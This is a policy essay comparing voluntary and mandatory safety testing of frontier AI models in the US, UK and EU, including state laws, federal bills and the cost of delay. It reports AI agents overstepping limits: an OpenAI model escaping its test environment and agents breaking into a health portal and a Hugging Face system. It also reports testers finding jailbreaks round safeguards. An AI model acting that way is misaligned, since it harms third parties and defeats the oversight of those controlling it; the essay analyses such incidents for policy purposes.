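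The administration had also forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models and delayed one of OpenAI's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) even says that a Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A developer that agrees to a review under these conditions may do so partly because it fears similar action if it refuses. The American experience is therefore weak evidence that cooperation works without compulsion.

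The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Their complaint seems fair, because a company can hardly volunteer for a process without seeing its rules.

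### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and commits each company to four layers of checks:

| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways |
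| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess the same controls |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal and external checkers, and see that the company fixes what they find |

The most useful promise is probably the outside audit, since developers do much of their own safety testing. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two auditors could measure different things. The audit reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers gives a national institute a role.

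*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a step away from the June order, which had officials examine the models, because the Accord relies on what Trump called "self-policing."

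Even so, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The administration soon began to press them. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy, and by early December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. It is too early to say what the auditors will find or whether the public will hear about it.

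### What cooperation has delivered

The clearest evidence for voluntary access is that companies have fixed flaws that government testers found through it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In some circumstances an attacker could have used them to take over the systems the agent was working with. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that its safeguards missed them. It redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

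AISI's broader results also suggest progress. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen about fortyfold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Several hours of work would deter a casual user but not a determined attacker, and AISI found a way past the protections of every system it tested.

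It is hard to say how much AISI contributed to this improvement. Developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, and they might have found some of the flaws themselves. They also have an interest in looking cooperative, so their accounts of quick repairs deserve some caution. But the ChatGPT Agent case is specific enough to be persuasive. Outsiders found two flaws, and the developer repaired them without a legal order.

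Voluntary access also gave the public facts it would otherwise have had to get from the companies. For example, AISI found that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. This benefit has shrunk in the US. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the country's institute from publishing its model assessments.

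These repairs all made it harder for people to misuse a model or take control of it. They don't show that a developer would respond as readily to evidence that a model's own operators were losing control of it. The remedy then might be to stop using the model, which would cost much more than repairing a filter.

### The dispute over British access

AISI's access to models became less certain in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and AISI did not get to test it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times, citing British officials, linked the episode to a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

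Around the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that the Cabinet Office cited that test when Burnham faced questions in Parliament about Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, gave a similar answer in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. He wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

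That defence is reasonable but limited. If two companies' best models have similar abilities, you can learn something about one by testing the other. But safeguards and the ways models misbehave differ between companies, so a test of Astra could not have found a flaw that only Mythos had.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. The companies had released several models two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. A British official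 confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

It is less clear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint treats the decision as a sign that Anthropic was complying. However, Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and Business Standard notes that Bloomberg's earlier report on the decision gave no reason for it. If the policy did apply to every new model, US officials may have finished with Astra before AISI received it, or OpenAI may have gone ahead anyway. Nobody involved has explained this publicly.

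The request fits the June order, under which the government sees a model before "other trusted partners" do. Its purpose is also sensible, because a model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet repaired their own systems, and the US government has many systems. CNA points out that the report came a day after Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. The reports did not give the length of the delay. A short delay would do AISI little harm, but a long one could mean that the institute starts its tests after a model is already on sale in Britain, when its findings are much less useful.

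In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express reports that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not the others. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported White House request, so the announcement doesn't show that AISI had got access to Mythos 5.1 or to the models released in late September. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident about the latest models but warned that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

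The system recovered at least in part through conversation, as its defenders would expect. But the dispute also showed that, however well AISI gets on with developers, it needs Washington's consent in practice as well as theirs. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, but that did not stop the White House from making its request. A British testing mandate would remove only the need for the developer's consent, because an American company would still have to answer to its own government.

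### What voluntary access leaves out

Even when everyone cooperates, the agreements focus on model releases, so they can miss internal deployment before a release and models that are never released. The June order lets a developer volunteer a model that is still under development, but nothing requires it to. A government could therefore be entirely unaware of a model that writes code and runs experiments inside a company.

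A coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the US Senate on 16 September to ask for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The coalition argued that developers' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Testing every internal model would be a considerable burden, though, because developers produce many experimental versions. Asking companies how they use these models would be a lighter option. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that developers be required to disclose how they use AI to build new models. Disclosure would address recursive self-improvement more directly than testing a finished model, because a test can't show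 whether people or AI did the work of building it.

Testers may also see a different model from the one customers get. AISI first tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, thezvi notes that a later AISI report showed a substantial gap between the abilities of that version and the final one. Developers keep improving a model until shortly before release, so with early access they have more time to fix problems, but testers learn less about the finished product. An agreement can provide for a second round of tests if the developer is willing to wait.

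Having access to models doesn't guarantee learning about incidents either. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian health portal in June 2026, but the public learned of it only in late September. The Senate letter accuses companies of not being fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Outsiders can't easily test that accusation without the information the companies are allegedly withholding.

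The UK already accepts compulsory reporting in cyber security. 10 Downing Street announced that a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. In the same announcement, Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent. It is odd that a water company would have to report an attack on itself while an AI developer could choose whether to report that its own system had attacked someone else.

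The last gap is that companies can refuse. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a safety regime shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge or whom they choose to brief. Voluntary systems also tend to attract the more careful companies, because those that have cut corners have the most to fear from testers. Open refusals seem to be rare so far, but coverage is uneven. For example, Meta signed the Accord in September but was not among the five companies that CNA listed in May as having US testing agreements.

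Some American politicians think access should be mandatory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill in November that would require developers to let the NSA examine covered models before release. MeriTalk reports that he values outside testing organisations but thinks they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill keeps the order's 30-day period and allows a 30-day extension.

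Governments can also make refusal costly without making it illegal. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring large developers to pass a security review to be eligible for government contracts. CNA reports that the rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. This would put pressure on companies that want to sell to the government, but a company that could do without those sales could still refuse.

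## What testing mandates require and how they are justified

Under a testing mandate, a developer cannot refuse testing. Mandates differ in who does the testing and what happens when a model does badly. Existing laws and proposals use four basic designs, often in combination.

| Design | When testing happens | What the tests look for | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and publishes | Before release, and regularly for models in internal use | Serious risks that the law lists, judged by the developer's own thresholds | The developer must do what its published plan says |
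| An independent evaluator checks | Usually once or twice a year | Whether the developer follows its plan and, in some proposals, how dangerous its models are | The developer has to answer the findings, and the evaluator may have to alert the government |
| The state tests | Before release | Mostly abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking | Officials advise the developer, which can still release the model |
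| The state must approve | Before release | Whatever the state has made a condition of release | The developer cannot release the model until it meets the condition |

### Laws that make developers test and publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law of this kind. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer of such a model that earns more than $500 million a year must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results it would treat as dangerous and what it would do about them. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

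SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which voluntary agreements tend to omit. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a bad test result does not by itself prevent a release. The state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads people about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also gives officials no emergency powers, one of the objections in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

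New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act originally differed from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York gives developers less time to report an incident than California does. Its law takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act puts similar duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers more models. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A code of practice supplies the detail, and developers can sign it to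 show that they comply. Signatories must always assess the risk of loss of control, and in many cases they are expected to bring in independent evaluators. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but the Act doesn't require approval before release.

SB 53 is based on the idea of "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that policymakers face an evidence dilemma because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may mean people get hurt first. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence that later laws can use.

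*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This support is notable because AEI is a free-market think tank that is usually wary of regulation. Its position fits what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

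California seems to have made more progress on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Singer and colleagues think the state still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Officials also have to decide how detailed a developer's framework must be and how to sort the incident reports they receive. One of the writers of the Singer report has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, so the group is close to both the companies and the officials. The law firm Akerman wrote in 2026 that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check whether a developer was following its own framework.

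### Adding an independent evaluator

Illinois tried to fix this with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law closely follows California's and New York's definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, developers that earn more than $500 million a year must also hire an independent third party to audit them annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). They must publish a redacted version of each report.

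*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Akerman compares SB 315 to US securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks but doesn't let the state decide whether their shares are a good buy.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is about two days' revenue, and the biggest developers earn many times more. If the audits change how developers behave, it will probably be because a bad report is embarrassing. Even so, the industry fought audit requirements. New York's legislature passed a similar one, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act after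 months of negotiation and heavy lobbying.

Several federal proposals would extend audits nationwide. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, CAISI would run this system with $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day, much heavier than those in Illinois. But a forum post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, calls the draft a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill because a developer could still release a model after a bad audit.

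Members of the House of Representatives introduced another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in summer 2026. It covers transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and would replace the state laws on those subjects. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee vote in September.

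Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, in which a bad result can have more serious consequences. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it, the process would work like this:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each large developer and its models. The developer may pay them, but the payment can't depend on what they find.
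2. If they find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they have 72 hours to tell the department.
3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.
4. The judge can do so only if very serious harm is both foreseeable and imminent. The bar is damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

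The word "imminent" makes this test hard to meet for loss of control. If a model has designed a weapon, officials can show the judge the design, but it is much harder to show that a model people have always managed to stop is about to become unstoppable. A judge who followed the wording strictly might have to wait until there was little time left to act.

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders. Anthropic has an interest in that protection because the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

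All of these proposals depend on evaluators having something reliable to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined OpenAI's plan for federal regulation and found that the plan's most important requirements, including third-party audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that did not yet exist. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but there is no agreed standard for deciding whether those were the right tests.

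### Testing and approval by the state

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes close to licensing. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned use. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the NSA didn't finish its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

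The deadline is reasonable, because without one an overworked agency could hold up a model indefinitely. But if the NSA has too few staff, models will be released without review. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on the NSA's budget and on how many models the Commerce Department chose to cover in the detailed rules.

The bill doesn't appear to cover loss of control. MeriTalk and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* both describe a review of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A deceptive model with no unusual skill at hacking or weapons could pass, which is much the same gap that the June order's hacking threshold leaves. Gottheimer has separately named accountability for rogue AI agents as a subject for the next Congress, which suggests he doesn't expect this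 bill to deal with it.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does cover loss of control. The bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have developers submit their models to the Energy Department before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) warns that the department could then nationalise the technology. But the bill only asks the department to propose options to Congress, which might include nationalisation.

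Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework for AI safety in October. NIST would set safety standards, and government and third-party testers would examine models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide suggested that government experts would test for weapons risks, while outside testers might look at whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The framework does not specify what would happen to a company that failed, and it has no legislative text yet.

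The British proposal gives the state the most power. *Guardrails for Growth*, from the Commons business committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, which the Society for Computers & Law lists in full. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable. Four concern information: the state has no legal right of access to models, and nobody is required to verify developers' claims independently, assess high-risk systems before deployment, or report incidents and near misses. Three concern intervention: weak controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment, no power to halt unsafe development, and too little protection against irreversible releases. The last two are inadequate liability rules and poor protection for whistleblowers.

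The committee's proposed regulator could pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. It would also reassess a system after any material change in its abilities, safeguards or use, which would help when testers have seen only an early version of a model. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the committee's plan would let the regulator act without first persuading a judge, though companies could presumably challenge its decisions.

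A state can also have the power to stop a model without any duty to test it. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill from July that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. This power is of limited use by itself because officials who have never examined a model may not know when to intervene.

### Which of them name loss of control

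| Law or proposal | Design | Does it name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer tests; the Commission may also test | Yes, in the code |
| California SB 53 | Developer tests | Yes, as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer tests | Yes, in similar terms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer tests; independent audit | Yes, as a model escaping its developer's control |
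| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer tests; independent audit | Yes, as a model circumventing oversight |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer reports; independent audit | Uncertain; a congressman sought to add containment in August |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluation; a judge may halt a model | Yes |
| American AI Security Act | State review, close to approval | No, as reported |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | State tests | Yes, very broadly |
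| Cantwell's framework | State and independent testing | Yes |
| *Guardrails for Growth* | Independent verification; a regulator may forbid release | Its ten gaps include containment |

A law that names loss of control may still miss its early stages. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The duty to report incidents is slightly wider. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

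The Hugging Face attack might have fallen outside this duty. As far as anyone knows, it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents used an unauthorised message board, but OpenAI could argue that this wasn't deception or that it didn't make a catastrophe more likely. A law meant to give the government early warning should clearly cover such an incident, as the Commons committee's proposal to require reports of near misses would.

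The definition matters more than the reporting deadline. California normally allows 15 days and Illinois allows 72 hours, and both shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But California starts counting only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done.

### Where the bills stand after the midterm elections

None of the federal proposals had become law by late November 2026, according to a survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. House leaders have referred the American AI Security Act to two committees, but unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the proposals.

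In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want strict regulation. But President Trump prefers light regulation and can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will lead to a modest compromise, which would probably look more like SB 53 than the American AI Security Act.

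A compromise might leave Americans with less protection than they have now, because several of the federal proposals would override state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing in the FRONTIER Act ties this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state laws would stay blocked, with nothing to replace them. One extra sentence in the act would fix this, according to the post.

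In Britain, the Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, but it can only recommend one. Burnham has so far asked companies to cooperate.

### How well the reasons for a mandate hold up

Supporters of mandates often start with harm to third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Developers who expect to pay for such harm have some reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and no payment makes up for mass deaths, so the threat of lawsuits is too weak to guard against the worst cases. This is a sound reason for the state to intervene, and it justifies a power to stop dangerous models as well as a duty to test them. However, it supports testing only to the extent that tests can find the danger.

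In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. She is right about much everyday harm. A hospital can limit what an AI agent may do with patient records, whichever company built the agent. But loss of control may well begin inside a developer, and no rule for hospitals would have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents broke out.

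The next reason is that developers know much more about their models than anyone else. California's legislature relied on this when it passed SB 53. It found that large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. A legal duty to report can fix that without much burden. This knowledge gap is a good argument for disclosure and independent checks, though it doesn't show that models should need state approval.

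Europe's experience suggests that a duty to report will not close the gap if its scope is unclear, because even a company that means to comply will be tempted to read the duty narrowly. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian health portal. The paper attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers.

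A mandate could also help careful developers compete with careless ones. A company that spends a month on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to test less even if all of them would prefer higher standards. The Commons committee found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI supports SB 315, which is consistent with this argument but also with a large company preferring rules it can easily afford.

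But laws like SB 53 and SB 315 only partly level the playing field, because each company writes its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to stop using any model that resists shutdown, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The first can be in breach if it keeps using such a model, while the second can do almost anything without breaching its framework. This gives lawyers a reason to make every promise vague. Common minimum standards, like those Cantwell wants NIST to write, would address this, but someone has to work out what they should be.

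Supporters answer worries about small companies by pointing to the thresholds, which allow lighter treatment for small firms. This weakens one objection to a mandate, though it isn't a reason to have one. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models now exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the three state laws. Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed it in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will presumably be well behind the best models at the time, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover companies it was never meant to cover.

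The threshold can also miss dangerous models, since better training methods may produce the same abilities with less computing. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) discusses the difficulty of drawing this line, and California already has officials review its definitions every year to address it. Revenue is an imperfect measure too. Under SB 53, a well-funded start-up with little income has to report incidents but doesn't have to publish its risk assessments. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proposal would cover such a company if it trained very large models and spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That seems better, because a company can build something dangerous long before it earns much money.

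The last reason is public trust. The Commons committee argues that good safeguards would give businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt AI, which it estimates could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure doesn't measure the effect of testing. If mandatory tests increased the gain by one per cent, they would add up to £4 billion, but it's uncertain whether they would increase it at all.

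Loss-of-control testing probably does little for ordinary adoption.

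## The objection that mandatory testing slows innovation

Critics think compulsory testing would do more harm than good, because it would slow down a technology that could bring enormous benefits. Their case has four parts:

1. Any delay to a better model also delays its benefits, such as new medicines.
2. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms and protects large ones from competition.
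3. Legislators can't foresee how AI will develop, so today's rules will fit later systems badly.
4. A country that slows itself down hands the lead to a rival.

If all four are right, a country could give up years of benefits and still face the same dangerous systems, built abroad under another country's rules.

President Trump mainly cites the race with China. When a reporter asked him in September whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", meaning super intelligence. Reports differ on the rest of that sentence. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as rejecting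 "robust regulation", while The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* reports the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would be a narrower objection to international rules.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, worries more about cost. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) gave the Chamber's view that a group of New York City bills could impose "significant compliance burdens without commensurate benefits for consumers". Some of those bills would cover ordinary chatbots and advertisements, and the Chamber asked the council to focus on clearly defined high-risk uses. Its objection applies less to a mandate limited to a few frontier models.

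Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he also describes the harm that delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

### What a month of delay costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI models' capabilities. The best score rises by about 14 to 15 points a year. A 30-day review, like the one in the American AI Security Act, would therefore delay about 1.2 points of progress.

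A 30-day delay is small compared with a year's progress, but the median model that reached the top of Epoch's index stayed there for only about seven weeks. If only one company had to wait 30 days, it could lose about three-fifths of its time in the lead. If its rivals faced the same review, the companies' order would stay the same and customers would get each model a month later.

Delays from testing could still seriously harm the public. If a hypothetical disease killed 120,000 people a year, and delaying a model by a month delayed the cure by a month, about 10,000 more people would die. But that would happen only if nothing else was holding up the cure. Clinical trials usually take years, and researchers could keep using the models already on sale.

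Economists have long argued that drug agencies have a reason to be too slow, because the public can identify patients whom an approved drug harmed but not patients who died waiting for one. An AI regulator could easily develop the same bias, since its officials would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a cure that arrived on time. The wait would be shorter than for drugs, however, because the proposed AI reviews would last weeks, while drug approval depends on trials in people.

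It also matters whether delays add up. If testing takes a month and the developer keeps building in the meantime, every model arrives just a month late. But if the developer couldn't start its next model until officials had finished, each review would push back all the later models, and a company that took four months over each model would progress a fifth more slowly. According to press accounts, the American AI Security Act would delay only releases. Amodei has proposed a delay that would add up, with the aim of slowing progress. A powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

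Two of the leading developers imposed delays of similar length on themselves in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks. In September, after further security failures, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. On 1 December it was still unclear whether that pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

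Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wants to use the time to improve the model's security and alignment. The delay didn't follow a particular incident. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

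| Delay | Length | Progress at Epoch's rate | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 0.6 points | 29% |
| 30-day review | 30 days | 1.2 points | 61% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 6 weeks | 1.7 points | 86% |
| Review with a 30-day extension | 60 days | 2.4 points | 122% |

These pauses suggest that a leading developer can survive a delay of several weeks, but not that every model should wait that long. OpenAI and Anthropic paused when they saw a reason to, whereas a mandate would also delay models with nothing wrong with them. But a review only postpones a release, while a pause in training slows progress itself. If testers could start during the months that a model often spends in internal use, the review might add very little delay. The worry about lost benefits is therefore fairly weak against a review with a short deadline, but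 much stronger against one with no deadline.

### Who bears the cost of compliance

Some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from French labour law, which puts a much heavier burden on companies with 50 or more employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) reasoned that if this burden discourages innovation, firms with just under 50 employees should innovate less, because success would push them over the threshold. They found that the share of innovating firms fell sharply just below the threshold, and that those firms also innovated less than others in response to a rise in demand.

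In a brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.8 per cent, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. After 20 years, the economy would be about 2 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The French result probably doesn't transfer well to frontier AI. Labour law makes it more expensive for many ordinary firms to grow, while a testing mandate would apply to a handful of very large developers. Aghion and colleagues also found that the regulation reduced only incremental innovation. When regulated firms did innovate, they tended to attempt something more radical. It is hard to say whether a new frontier model is an incremental innovation or a radical one.

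The lesson about thresholds does carry over. A developer could avoid the duties that California's law attaches to frontier models by training a model with slightly less computing than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Customers would get a slightly weaker model.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites direct estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both figures and traces the 17 per cent to a 2021 study, three years before the Act became law. Neither figure is specific to frontier developers.

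The two estimates lead to quite different conclusions for a large model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. For a $100 million model, a fixed cost of €400,000 would add roughly half a per cent, while a 17 per cent cost would add $17 million. The 17 per cent would be a real burden, but it would not favour big companies, because every company would pay the same share. Only the fixed cost favours them, and it is small for a model of this size.

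Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks regulation would benefit large developers. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that when only companies with many lawyers can afford to comply with the rules, those companies end up writing them and shutting others out. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and Illinois address much of this concern, since most start-ups earn far less.

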